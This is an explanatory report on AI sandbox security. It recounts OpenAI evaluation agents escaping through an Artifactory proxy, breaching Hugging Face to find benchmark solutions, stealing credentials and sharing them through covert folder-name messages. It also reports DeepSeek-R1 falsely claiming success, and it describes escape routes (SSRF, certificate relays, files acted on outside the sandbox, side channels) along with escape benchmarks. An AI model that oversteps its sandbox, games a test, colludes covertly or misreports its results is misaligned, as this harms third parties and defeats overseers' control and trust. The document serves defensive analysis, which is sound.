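### The package proxy in OpenAI's tests

The best-documented failure of a permitted service happened at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, the benchmark of 898 patched flaws, with the usual safeguards against hacking switched off. According to OpenAI's August technical report, each run had its own container with no direct internet access. Some agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them contact an internal copy of Artifactory, JFrog's program for downloading packages from public sites and storing them.

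So the agents could contact Artifactory, and Artifactory could contact the internet. Artifactory wasn't confined, so by Lampson's rule OpenAI had to trust it, in this case to fetch only packages.

The agents got through it with **server-side request forgery**, a flaw that lets an attacker make a server send network requests that the attacker can't send directly. The container's network rules could work perfectly and still not stop this, because the agents contacted only the server they were allowed to contact.

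OpenAI had already seen this happen. In May, agents in a training run first reached outside websites through Artifactory. In late June, other agents used a different flaw to become Artifactory's administrators. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but the staff on call advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs like these that OpenAI missed or didn't act on.

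| Time in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents first reach outside websites through Artifactory |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to Artifactory |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI takes Artifactory offline, blocks the known routes and rebuilds it |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt Artifactory |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server discloses its own credentials to the agents |
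| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face server |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the evaluation |

OpenAI had restarted its hacking evaluations only on 7 July, and agents got through the rebuilt Artifactory after about 47 hours. JFrog later credited OpenAI with eight CVEs in Artifactory in its release notes (Willison, 2026).

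### What the agents reached

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, believes the agents were trying to cheat. According to its later timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the agents had inferred that the company might hold the benchmark's solutions. This fits OpenAI's finding that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from a group of 198 that no model had ever solved.

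The agents found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. Hugging Face's servers automatically process the datasets that users upload, so the agents uploaded datasets that abused this processing. One made a server return its own secret credentials, and another made a server run commands. Elastic, a security company, notes that Hugging Face at first described both as ways to run code, then clarified that one only disclosed files.

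The agents had administrative access to parts of several groups of machines less than 13 hours after they first ran code on one server. They eventually ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took credentials for the company's private network and its messaging system.

The damage was smaller than this access would have allowed. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and the company checked its published software packages and found them clean. According to a later account relayed by Elastic, the only customer content the agents accessed was challenge solutions in five datasets. The agents also changed one private code repository and proposed an edit to the source code, which was never released.

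The containers also failed to isolate the agents from each other. Roughly 1,200 agents were involved, according to an unpaid assessment by Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. They left each other messages in the names of Artifactory's folders, and these messages made credentials stolen by one agent available to the others. The folder names were a covert channel in Lampson's sense. In May, agents had done much the same with ordinary files, using only the access that OpenAI had given them.

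Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July, twelve days after they had reached the internet.

OpenAI then removed Artifactory from this environment and at first denied all outbound network access. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines, with independent sets of network controls at the sandbox and around the whole cluster. It also bars high-risk work from reaching the internet, even indirectly, except through a service that supplies stored copies of web content. Hugging Face closed the paths that had let datasets run code, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

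Moving the agents into stronger virtual machines wouldn't have closed the route through Artifactory. Removing Artifactory did.

### Was it only a configuration error?

Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed misconfigured evaluations in 2026. Anthropic's models breached three real organisations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). If a test has a connection that its designers meant to leave out, a model can reach real systems without breaking through any barrier. One could conclude that all these incidents were configuration errors and reveal little about sandboxing itself.

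Horatau (2026), a security engineer, calls the incident a failure of design and operations in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*. OpenAI isolated its agents from each other but gave them all access to one shared service with a network connection. Horatau is right that this was a serious and familiar mistake, and the messages in May needed no software flaw.

But the configuration error was only part of the cause. OpenAI tightened the configuration on 5 and 6 July by removing the login shared by all the containers and restricting the requests that agents could make. The agents then found another vulnerability that JFrog hadn't known about. Until then, no list of recommended settings could have included switching off the faulty feature.

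The agents also got past ordinary isolation, so the incident isn't a pure example of a sandbox failing despite sound isolation code. On 9 July, two agents independently gained full administrative rights in the virtual machine around their containers. OpenAI doesn't explain how. Its network controls then stopped one of them from reaching the internet directly, and that agent went through Artifactory instead. Other agents had reached the internet the day before, so the attack on Hugging Face didn't require breaking out of the container.

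On 19 July, agents used a recent, publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to escape a container running Artifactory and take over the machine underneath, which OpenAI hadn't patched. From there they gained control of the whole cluster and read 956 stored secrets. This part of the incident was an ordinary container escape of the kind the previous section described. OpenAI says it did not contribute to the Hugging Face attack.

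If "configuration" includes every decision to connect a sandbox to something, nearly all these failures were configuration errors. But with a definition that broad, calling them configuration errors doesn't show that the sandboxing worked. An owner needs to know whether the program can reach the secret, and that depends as much on the sandbox's connections as on the kernel.

### Approved sites that pass data on

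Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, treats the network as a separate boundary. According to Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, Vercel Sandbox runs code in small Firecracker virtual machines, and its firewall runs on the host, where code in the sandbox can't change it. In 2026 Vercel offered hackers rewards from a $1 million pool and counted defeating the firewall as a success even if the attacker never left the virtual machine.

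On 12 October 2026, the security startup AIR announced a way for an agent to send data out of a sandbox through an approved server. Websites prove their identity with digital certificates, and some servers contact another address while they check a certificate. AIR showed that an agent could send a specially made certificate to an approved server, which would then contact the attacker's server and pass the data on. Smalley (2026) reports in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that the sandbox itself never contacted the attacker's server.

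No patch existed when AIR published. Its co-founder said Vercel had asked for time because it wasn't yet clear how to fix the problem. AIR had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw but couldn't rule it out. This account comes from AIR, which sells security products, and Vercel had not yet commented.

Any filter that checks only where a message is going has no control over what the recipient does with it. An approved server that fetches addresses on request, republishes text or forwards messages can send data somewhere the owner never approved. A short list of destinations helps only if none of them can pass on the attacker's data, and few useful internet services meet that condition.

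### Files that a trusted program acts on

An AI coding agent has to write files, and the sandbox typically lets it write only inside the project's folder. But the developer's other tools run outside the sandbox and read the same folder, and some of the files in it specify which programs those tools run.

Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, reported seven ways to get past the sandboxes of four coding agents: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. All three researchers work for Pillar Security, which sells a product for monitoring such agents. Four of the seven escapes depended on files that something outside the sandbox later acted on.

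| What went wrong | Findings | Tools affected |
|---|---|---|
| A program outside the sandbox acted on files the agent had written | 4 | Cursor (3), Antigravity (1) |
| The rules allowed an operation that was more powerful than it looked | 2 | Codex, Antigravity |
| The agent could give orders to a privileged program on the same computer | 1 | Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI |

In one of the Cursor findings, the agent changed the project's own copy of the Python interpreter, the program that runs Python code. An extension outside the sandbox then started that copy to find out which version of Python the project used. The operating system's isolation blocked neither step, because the agent had written only where it had permission and the extension was doing its normal work.

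Pillar lists five of the seven findings as fixed. Google downgraded the other two, both in Antigravity, because an attacker would first have to trick a user or get them to trust a project containing hidden instructions for the agent. That is a reasonable argument when the attacker is an outsider, but an agent that is itself the attacker is already inside the sandbox and can write the files without tricking anyone.

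The attack on Hugging Face worked in a similar way, because its servers acted on datasets that the agents had written. The agents also tried this on OpenAI by getting Artifactory to store their container image under the name of a trusted one. Any machine that later requested the trusted image would have run theirs. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran the agents' image.

Checking for dangerous file names isn't a reliable defence. Another flaw found in Cursor made it possible to bypass rules protecting Git's settings, because Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, doesn't require its settings folder to have the usual name. Cohen and colleagues recommend running the helper programs under the agent's own restrictions where possible. This is safer, but the programs may then lose access that the developer needs them to have.

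### Leaks through timing

Lampson's covert channels require a program that has the secret and deliberately sends it out. In a side channel, the program leaks the secret by accident, and the attacker only has to watch. A covert channel therefore lets data out of the sandbox, while a side channel can let the confined program read data outside it.

Spectre, a group of processor flaws disclosed in January 2018, made side channels a practical problem for any sandbox that shares a processor with something secret. To save time, a modern processor guesses what a program will do next and starts on it early. An attacker can influence these guesses to make another program load data in a pattern that depends on a secret. If a guess is wrong, the processor throws away the results, but the data it loaded stays for a while in the cache, a small and very fast memory. Cached data takes less time to read,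 so the attacker can work out from timing what the processor loaded and infer the secret from it.

This leak can occur even when every line of the kernel and hypervisor is correct, because it comes from speculative work whose results the processor discarded. For the same reason, a proof that a kernel enforces its rules may not cover timing.

Processor makers and kernel developers have added many defences since 2018, but researchers keep finding gaps. In September 2025, a team at ETH Zurich published VMScape, an attack that an ordinary program can run from inside a virtual machine. Existing defences kept the guest from influencing the processor's guesses in the host's kernel, but did not completely protect the QEMU process on the host. On AMD's Zen 4 processors, the attack read QEMU's memory at 32 bytes per second, and it found and leaked a disk encryption key in 772 seconds. Linux developers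 responded by clearing the stored guesses before QEMU runs, which slows common workloads by about 1%.

VMScape is an attack from a guest virtual machine on its host. The same month, researchers at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam described an attack from one virtual machine on another in Google's cloud. They combined two older types of processor flaw, each of which had seemed manageable alone, and recovered a web server's private key from the other machine in about half a day.

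These rates are tiny compared with an internet connection, but they are enough to leak a small secret. The table compares VMScape with the first Spectre demonstration, which leaked data within a single program, and NetSpectre, a 2018 attack that read memory over a network without running any code on the target.

| Attack | Measured rate | Time to leak a 256-bit key | Time to leak one terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
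| First Spectre demonstration | About 10,000 bytes per second | 3 milliseconds | 3 years |
| VMScape | 32 bytes per second | 1 second | 1,000 years |
| NetSpectre | 15 bits per hour | 17 hours | 60 million years |

These times exclude the search for the secret, which took most of VMScape's 772 seconds. Even so, they show why the bandwidth limit that Thiergart and colleagues propose suits model weights but not keys. A leaked key may also give access to the larger data by a faster route. At Hugging Face, the agents used short stolen credentials to download far larger files, including one of 731 MB.

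### What an air gap removes and what it leaves

A separate computer with no network connection to the outside has an **air gap**. This removes the package proxy, the DNS lookups and the approved websites. If nobody else's secrets are on the isolated computer, it also removes attacks like Spectre, because the attacker and the secret no longer share a processor.

A real air gap would have kept the agents in OpenAI's tests from reaching Hugging Face. They could still have attacked everything on their side of the gap, so the owner has to decide what to put there. If the isolated network had included OpenAI's store of 956 secrets, the agents could have read them but would have had no connection to send them over.

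Data can also leave an isolated computer through physical effects. Mordechai Guri of Ben-Gurion University and his colleagues have demonstrated many of these channels. In 2015, they used heat to send between one and eight bits per hour between two computers up to 40 centimetres apart. In 2024, Guri used radio signals from a computer's memory to send about 1,000 bits per second over a few metres. The attacker needs malicious code on the isolated computer and a receiver nearby. In a guarded data centre, these channels are probably a smaller risk than someone carrying a USB drive, but an AI agent in the sandbox already meets the first requirement.

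The main drawback of an air gap is inconvenience. Artifactory supplied the agents' software on demand, but with an air gap someone has to choose the software in advance and carry it across. The files that people bring out can also do harm. If a developer copies a coding agent's finished project from an isolated computer to a laptop, the tools on the laptop will read the agent's files just as Cursor's extension did.

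## How are sandboxes tested against skilled attackers, and what does passing show?

A sandbox's own code can still have flaws after its owner has closed the escape routes through settings, proxies and shared files. Owners usually look for these flaws by having skilled people, or now AI models, try to escape. An escape reveals a real flaw, but a test without one is harder to interpret, because what it shows depends on who tried, how hard they tried, and whether they would have reported a success.

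### Hired attackers

Many organisations hire a red team, a group of specialists who attack a system with the owner's permission and report what they find. The owner can give them the source code and let them start inside the sandbox, which saves the time an outsider would spend getting in. In 1972, Anderson doubted that people can learn much about a system's security from a red team's failure to break it, and the slow decline in the rate at which flaws are discovered supports him.

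Suppose a kernel's developers have spent a million hours testing it and that, as in the earlier example with k = 10, an attacker who uses their methods needs about 100,000 hours to find another flaw. A red team of four people working for three weeks puts in 480 hours and has a 99.5% chance of finding nothing, even though flaws remain. A state that assigns a thousand people to the same kernel for a year puts in about two million hours and should expect to find 11 flaws. (The expected number is k × ln(1 + T/t), where t is the developers' hours and T the attacker's.) A clean report from the small team is therefore almost no evidence that the kernel would withstand an attack by the state.

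Red teams are much better at finding mistakes in an organisation's own set-up, such as a default password or an exposed control interface. Nobody else has searched that set-up, and a specialist can often spot such mistakes within hours.

### Standing rewards

A reward programme, or bug bounty, pays anyone who reports a flaw. It can run for years and attract far more people than an owner could hire. In June 2024 Google opened one called kvmCTF for KVM, the hypervisor inside the Linux kernel. Participants book time on a guest virtual machine and try to attack the host. Google (2024) set the payments by how much control they gain:

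| Result against the host | Reward |
|---|---|
| Full escape from the virtual machine | $250,000 |
| Writing to any chosen memory address | $100,000 |
| Reading from any chosen memory address | $50,000 |
| Writing to memory at a limited range of addresses | $50,000 |
| Crashing the host | $20,000 |
| Reading memory at a limited range of addresses | $10,000 |

Techzine reports that the programme pays for zero-days but excludes flaws in QEMU. QEMU has over ten times as much code as KVM, so when a virtual machine uses both, the programme leaves most of that code untested, even if it goes a long time without a successful claim.

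In July 2026 Google paid the full $250,000 for Januscape, an escape that the researcher Hyunwoo Kim had found (Ars Technica, *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes*, 2026). The flaw had been in the kernel since 2010. Most machines skip the flawed code unless they run one virtual machine inside another, and few people had reviewed it, according to a security director quoted in SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape*. Kim's public demonstration only crashes the host, as Arnold (2026) pointed out for the company behind Ubuntu Linux in *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available*. Outsiders therefore can't check the full escape, though Google's payment is good evidence that it worked.

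By then the reward had been on offer for two years. It was already possible to escape from KVM in 2025, even though no escape was public.

Google has changed its rewards for reporting security flaws in its Chrome browser several times as AI models have improved. Under a March 2025 version of its *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, a basic report of a sandbox escape earned up to $25,000, and one demonstrating that the attacker could run code earned up to $250,000. One researcher received the full $250,000 that August (Paganini, 2025, *Chrome sandbox escape nets security researcher $250,000 reward*).

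In spring 2026 Google cut the base reward for memory errors to $500, and researchers complained that some payments had fallen to a tenth of their previous level, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*. Google also dropped its special bonuses for taking over the renderer, the confined process that handles a web page. Android Authority's *Google will pay you $1.5M if you can hack Pixel's Titan M2* (2026) quotes Google's reason, that AI had made such finds "almost routine". In October Google raised the base reward to $2,000. The most serious single flaws, including sandbox escapes that don't involve a memory error, now earn up to $20,000, according to Help Net Security's *Google quadruples Chrome bug bounty base pay* (2026).

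Google kept a much larger bonus for a complete exploit chain, $250,000 if it works from a web page or $200,000 if it needs a particular browser feature switched on. From 30 April it limited these bonuses to four, and by 16 October it had paid all of them, according to OKdiario's *Hasta 20.000 dólares por un solo error* (2026). This is unusually direct evidence about complete chains. Outsiders apparently produced at least four in under six months against one of the most heavily tested programs in the world. The true number could be much higher, because anyone with another chain had little reason to report it once the bonuses ran out.

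Reward programs also miss flaws. In 2026 Google's own AI system found a sandbox escape that had been in Chrome for more than 13 years and could have let a compromised renderer read files on the computer, according to Help Net Security's *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities* (2026). Google had been paying outsiders to report Chrome flaws that whole time, and it can't tell whether they all missed this one or someone found it and didn't report it. Two Chrome releases that summer fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 releases combined.

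Mozilla's highest reward for reporting a Firefox flaw, including a sandbox escape, has been $20,000. If outsiders had reported the twelve sandbox escapes that Mozilla's own staff found for a single release in October, Mozilla would have paid them up to $240,000.

### An escape found in Vercel's challenge

In October 2026, Vercel's $1 million challenge led Paulos Yibelo's team at pwn.ai to find PwnEscape, a serious flaw in the Linux host's networking code that a guest virtual machine could reach through its simulated network card. The flaw was in neither KVM nor Firecracker, according to iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout*, though early reports, including Cybernews' *Massive zero-day*, described it as a flaw in KVM. It had been in the kernel since version 4.4, released in January 2016.

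The team showed that a guest on Vercel's production machines could read some of the host's memory. They gained full control only on their own laboratory machines, according to Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud*. There they ran Firecracker with full administrative rights and without its jailer, the wrapper that normally limits what an attacker can do after taking over Firecracker. Amazon said its own cloud services were unaffected.

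The team found the flaw in three days with an automated system that used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the model queries cost less than $700. That figure leaves out the work of the people who directed the search and checked the results, as well as whatever the team spent on building the system and on earlier searches that found nothing. The query cost was still a small fraction of the $50,000 that Vercel paid.

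### Contests

At Pwn2Own, a hacking contest, entrants attack up-to-date products on stage within a time limit, and the organisers buy the flaws and pass them to the vendors. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports that the May event paid $1,298,250 for 47 zero-days, an average of about $27,600 each. STARLabs SG, a security company, earned $200,000 for escaping a virtual machine under VMware ESXi and running code across the boundary between two customers.

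Another team tried to exploit ESXi the same day and ran out of time. If that had been the only team to try, ESXi would have passed the contest despite containing the flaw that STARLabs SG used.

A contest can't show how likely an attacker is to succeed, because people enter only when they already have an exploit that they expect to work. Eight of the nine attempts on the last day in Berlin worked, but this doesn't mean that a product's owner faces an 89% chance of a break-in. Nor is a product necessarily secure because nobody attacked it at the contest. It may be that nobody could break it, or that the prize was too small.

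### What a price measures

Exploit brokers buy working exploits and sell them on, usually to governments. They pay far more than vendors do, and they want the flaw kept secret rather than fixed. In its 2024 price list, Crowdfense, one of the few brokers to publish its prices, offered up to $3 million for a Chrome exploit and $5 million to $7 million for one that takes over an iPhone. When Vercel paid $50,000 for PwnEscape, an engineer quoted by Cybernews claimed it would have fetched $1 million "in the underground", but he gave no evidence.

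| Buyer | What it pays for | Highest price | Recent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, kvmCTF | Escape from a KVM virtual machine | $250,000 | Paid in July 2026 |
| Google, Chrome | Complete exploit chain | $250,000 | All four bonuses paid by mid-October 2026 |
| Google, Chrome | Single sandbox escape | $20,000 | Price set in October 2026 |
| Mozilla, Firefox | Sandbox escape | $20,000 | |
| Vercel | Defeat of its sandbox | $50,000 | Paid in October 2026 |
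| Pwn2Own | ESXi escape that reaches another customer | $200,000 | Paid in May 2026 |
| Crowdfense | Chrome exploit, for resale | $3 million | Price listed in 2024 |

Stuart Schechter proposed in 2002 that the market price of a new vulnerability could measure how secure a program is. If a buyer's offer of $250,000 for an exploit stays open for a year and nobody comes forward, then probably nobody willing to deal with that buyer could make the exploit for much less. The price therefore shows roughly what the next exploit would cost an attacker starting from scratch. On RAND's scale, $250,000 is far beyond the professional with $10,000 but well within the budget of a crime syndicate.

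An exploit's price doesn't show how many exploits remain to be found. A program might have ten flaws that are moderately hard to find or thousands that are each extremely hard to find, and the next exploit could cost the same in both cases. A state that bought or built its exploit years ago can also escape the sandbox at almost no extra cost, whatever the exploit would sell for today.

Prices also reflect the buyer's needs. Google cut its Chrome rewards in spring, partly because it had received a flood of AI-written reports, and raised some of them again in October. Chrome's security presumably didn't change in step with the rewards. Vendors and brokers also buy slightly different things, since a broker normally needs a reliable tool that its customers can use, while a vendor may pay for a short demonstration that a flaw exists.

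### SandboxEscapeBench

With AI models as attackers, testers can repeat an attack many times under the same conditions, which is impractical with human experts. The most careful public example is SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark of container escapes published in March 2026 by Marchand and colleagues from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Each container runs inside a virtual machine, which holds a secret file outside the container. A model that escapes the container can read the file but is still confined to the virtual machine.

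A security expert rated the 18 tasks from 1 to 5 for difficulty, and two others broadly agreed. Level 1 tasks have an obvious misconfiguration that an expert could exploit in under ten minutes. Level 5 tasks need a sophisticated exploit, typically against the kernel, and would take an expert one to two hours. Marchand and colleagues ran each model five times on each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (word fragments a model reads and writes) per run.

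| Difficulty | Tasks | GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 | Mythos Preview, tested later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 6 | High success rates | Solved every task |
| 3 | 7 | 40% of runs each | Solved every task |
| 4–5 | 5 | No successes | Solved every task |

"Solved" here means at least one success in five runs. Opus 4.5 succeeded in about half of its runs (the paper gives 49% in one place and 56% in another). The smaller Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 18%, mostly on the simplest misconfigurations.

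Each tenfold increase in the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Many runs cost around a dollar, so an attacker could easily afford much longer ones. The smooth trend is an average over many flaws, and a model might make no visible progress against a particular flaw until it has used a million tokens. Marchand and colleagues therefore warn against ruling out a vulnerability because no model has exploited it within a given budget.

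To test how much of the difficulty lay in finding the flaw, they also told the models which one was present. With fewer than 100,000 tokens, the hint made both GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 much faster. With larger budgets, it roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success rate on the hard tasks, but GPT-5 did about as well without it. Reading a public description of an unpatched flaw may therefore make an attacker much more dangerous.

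### The benchmark saturates

Within two months of publication, Marchand and colleagues tested several newer models, this time with up to 100 million tokens per run. Mythos Preview solved all 18 tasks at least once. It failed in 14 runs, and in each the sandbox had stopped responding after the model ran a destructive exploit. If it made the full 90 runs, its success rate was 84%.

| Model | Failed runs | Failures in which the sandbox had crashed |
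|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 14 | 14 (100%) |
| Opus 4.6 | 31 | 20 (65%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 30 | 19 (63%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 32 | 15 (47%) |

Some of the improvement since March came from a budget forty times larger. But the other three new models had the same budget and failed about twice as often as Mythos Preview, so the model also mattered.

Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because, in real use, it would attract attention and stop the agent. That is reasonable for a carefully watched system, but many container systems restart crashed programs automatically, so an attacker might get another try before anyone looked at the logs. The crashes typically came about a tenth of the way through an attempt, so these runs also provide little evidence of what the model could have done with the rest of its budget.

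Better exploits may crash less. Cheng and colleagues report that in ExploitBench, the test on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview wrote an almost perfectly reliable exploit for a flaw where the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time. One of the benchmark's creators and the developer of an earlier exploit had discussed the approach it used but dismissed it as too complex.

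### Testing the attacker or testing the sandbox

Every container in SandboxEscapeBench has a planted weakness, so the results don't measure the chance of escaping from a container with current patches and sensible settings. Nobody has measured the success rate for such a container, where 84% would be alarming.

Hypervisors, side channels, zero-days and watchful defenders are also outside the benchmark's scope. According to AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, the institute keeps a second set of tasks private for its own evaluations, and the paper doesn't include those results. Leaving out defenders makes escape look easier than it is in practice, because a real defender may notice and respond. Other omissions could make escape look harder, since the models had no web search or long-term memory. Marchand and colleagues expect that more elaborate agents might do better.

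Inspect Evals' *SandboxBench* comes closer to testing a sandbox. It includes an ordinary Docker container with no deliberate flaw, and owners can substitute their own. To pass, a model must write a file on the host, not just read one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, didn't escape the ordinary container, even with hints about general techniques. It got data past the network restrictions in all three tests of those restrictions, which supports the earlier point that blocking leaks is a separate problem from blocking escapes. The model is now old, and the published result covers very few attempts.

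A failed attempt may also mean that the model didn't really try. In SandboxEscapeBench, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% of runs, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5. It refused four of the 18 tasks and stopped before using up its budget in 92% of its failures, whereas Opus 4.5 always continued until its tokens ran out. Marchand and colleagues suggest that a change in training may have weakened GPT-5.2's skills as an agent, but they can't tell whether it did. An owner who tested a sandbox only with a model like this could credit the sandbox for failures caused by the model's reluctance. An attacker would choose a different model or find a way around the refusals.

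An owner also can't rely on a model's own report of whether it succeeded. DeepSeek-R1 wrongly reported success in 87% of its failed runs. SandboxEscapeBench avoids this problem by checking for an exact secret string, which a model can't guess.

### AI attackers on a simulated network

Escaping may be only the start of an attack. The agents in OpenAI's tests did most of their damage after reaching other people's machines. AISI measures this later stage with simulated company networks. One of them, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

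In April 2026 AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the test, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The network had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so the result doesn't show that it could take over a well-defended company.

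It does show that an owner shouldn't expect an escaped agent to stop at the first obstacle. PwnEscape is more recent and probably better evidence about models' ability to find new sandbox flaws, because GPT-5.6 Sol helped find one that nobody had planted. Still, people guided that search, and we can't tell from one success how often such searches fail.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose an owner runs a strong AI model against a sandbox n times and it never escapes. Let p be the chance of an escape in any one attempt. If the attempts are independent and p stays the same, the chance of a clean record is

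(1 − p)ⁿ

The **95% upper bound** is the value of p at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time. Any larger p would make the record even more surprising. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Attempts without an escape | 95% upper bound on the chance per attempt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
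| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

Five runs per task are enough to compare models across a whole benchmark, but too few to show much about any one sandbox. A model that fails all five could still have an almost 50% chance of success on each run.

At a dollar per run, 30,000 attempts would cost about $30,000, which many companies could afford. Longer attempts are more realistic but more expensive. If the cost rises in proportion to the token limit, a run of 100 million tokens would cost around $40, and 30,000 such runs would cost about $1.2 million.

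Even a bound of 1 in 10,000 may not be enough, because the owner cares about the chance of any escape during the whole time the sandbox is in use. An AI company might run millions of agent sessions. Suppose the owner makes n clean test attempts and the sandbox then faces m attempts in use. The upper bound on the chance of at least one escape is

1 − 0.05^(m/n)

If the number of attempts in use (m) equals the number of tests (n), the upper bound on the chance of any escape is 95%. Even after 30,000 tests without an escape, one could therefore still be very likely in the next 30,000 attempts. To lower this bound to 5%, the owner needs about 58 times as many tests as there will be attempts in use, all without an escape.

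Most sessions in ordinary use aren't escape attempts, which helps the owner a lot. If only one session in a thousand involves a serious attempt, a million sessions contain a thousand attempts, and 58,000 clean tests would be enough. But the owner would have to know that fraction, and a single hostile document that many agents read could change it overnight. (The bound also ignores whatever the owner believed about the sandbox before testing it.)

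### Why the attempts aren't independent

The calculation assumes that each attempt is independent and has the same chance of success, but one model's attempts to exploit software tend to succeed or fail together. If the only reachable flaw is of a kind that the model never notices, all 30,000 runs will fail, and they will provide little more information than the first few hundred. The bound may then be correct for that model but useless for predicting what a better one will do.

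GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each made 25 runs on the five hardest tasks in SandboxEscapeBench without a success, which gives an upper bound of 11% on each model's chance of success per run. Mythos Preview then solved all five. If its chance had been 11% per run, it would have done so less than 2% of the time. The sandboxes were the same, but the attacker was stronger and had a larger budget, so the old bound no longer applied. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within six to twelve months. An owner who had tested only with the older models would need to retest well before then.

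Different attackers also tend to look in the same places. Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports that the company now gets 15 times as many duplicate bug reports as in 2023, which it links to researchers' use of AI. Google doesn't say how much the total number of reports has grown, so we can't tell whether the share of duplicates has risen. At Pwn2Own, three of the eight successful exploits on the last day used at least one flaw that someone else had already found. A sandbox's owner shouldn't count people who search it with the same few AI models as independent searchers.

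An attacker who learns from failure breaks the assumption in a more dangerous way. Suppose an escape takes three successive steps, and the attacker has a 1 in 100 chance of completing each. If every attempt starts from the beginning, each has a 1 in a million chance of success, and there is a 97% chance that 30,000 test attempts all fail. If each attempt instead starts where the best earlier one stopped and tries the next step, the attacker needs about 300 attempts on average to escape.

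The agents that attacked Hugging Face pooled what they had learned in much this way. A test that resets the sandbox and clears the model's memory before every run would have missed this. A better test would let agents keep notes and work together over a long period, but each campaign would count as only one attempt, so after five campaigns without an escape the bound would again be 45%.

The sandbox also changes. Google is trying out two security releases of Chrome a week, and every update can remove old flaws and add new ones. An owner who makes 30,000 attempts over a month will have tested several versions, but users will be running a newer one the following month.

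## How much do extra layers and faster patching add?

Testing can't show that a sandbox has no way out, so careful owners put other barriers behind it to keep one failure from giving the attacker everything. Security engineers call this **defence in depth**. Owners also try to patch quickly, to give attackers less time to use each flaw. Both measures help, but extra layers usually add much less protection than multiplying the layers' failure rates would suggest, and quick patching does little against flaws that only the attacker knows about.

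### Multiplying the chances

Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of getting through each of two layers within a year. If the layers fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%.

Now suppose there is a 3% chance of some event that defeats both layers at once, while each layer's total chance of failure stays at 10%. When that event doesn't happen, each layer fails with probability q, where 0.03 + 0.97q = 0.1, so q is about 0.072. The chance that both fail is then

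0.03 + 0.97q² ≈ 0.035, or 3.5%.

Nearly all of this comes from the shared cause, so adding more layers of the same sort hardly helps:

| Layers | All independent | 3% shared cause | 0.3% shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.04% | 0.4% |
| 8 | 0.000001% | 3% | 0.3% |

If the layers have a 3% shared cause of failure, reducing it to 0.3% helps the owner more than adding six layers. RAND's benchmark for its top security level is eight independent layers, and making them independent is the hard part.

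Nobody can confirm the figure in the bottom left of the table by testing, because the 3/n rule from the previous section would require about 300 million attempts without an escape. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, made the same objection about safety-critical software at NASA, arguing that experiments can't justify assuming independence when the claimed failure rates are extremely low.

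Layers can share a cause of failure in several ways:

- **The same kernel.** Firecracker's virtual machine and the process sandbox around it both rely on the host's kernel. An attacker who takes over that kernel, for example through a flaw like PwnEscape, has defeated both.
- **The same library.** In 2026 Mythos Preview built an exploit for wolfSSL, an encryption library on billions of devices, that let an attacker forge the certificates websites use to prove their identity, according to Anthropic. Two barriers that both checked certificates with wolfSSL would have accepted the same forgery.
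- **The same administrator.** One person may make the same mistake in both layers, or one stolen password may open both.
- **The same attacker.** Someone skilled enough to break one layer is more likely than average to be able to break the next.

### Programs that failed together

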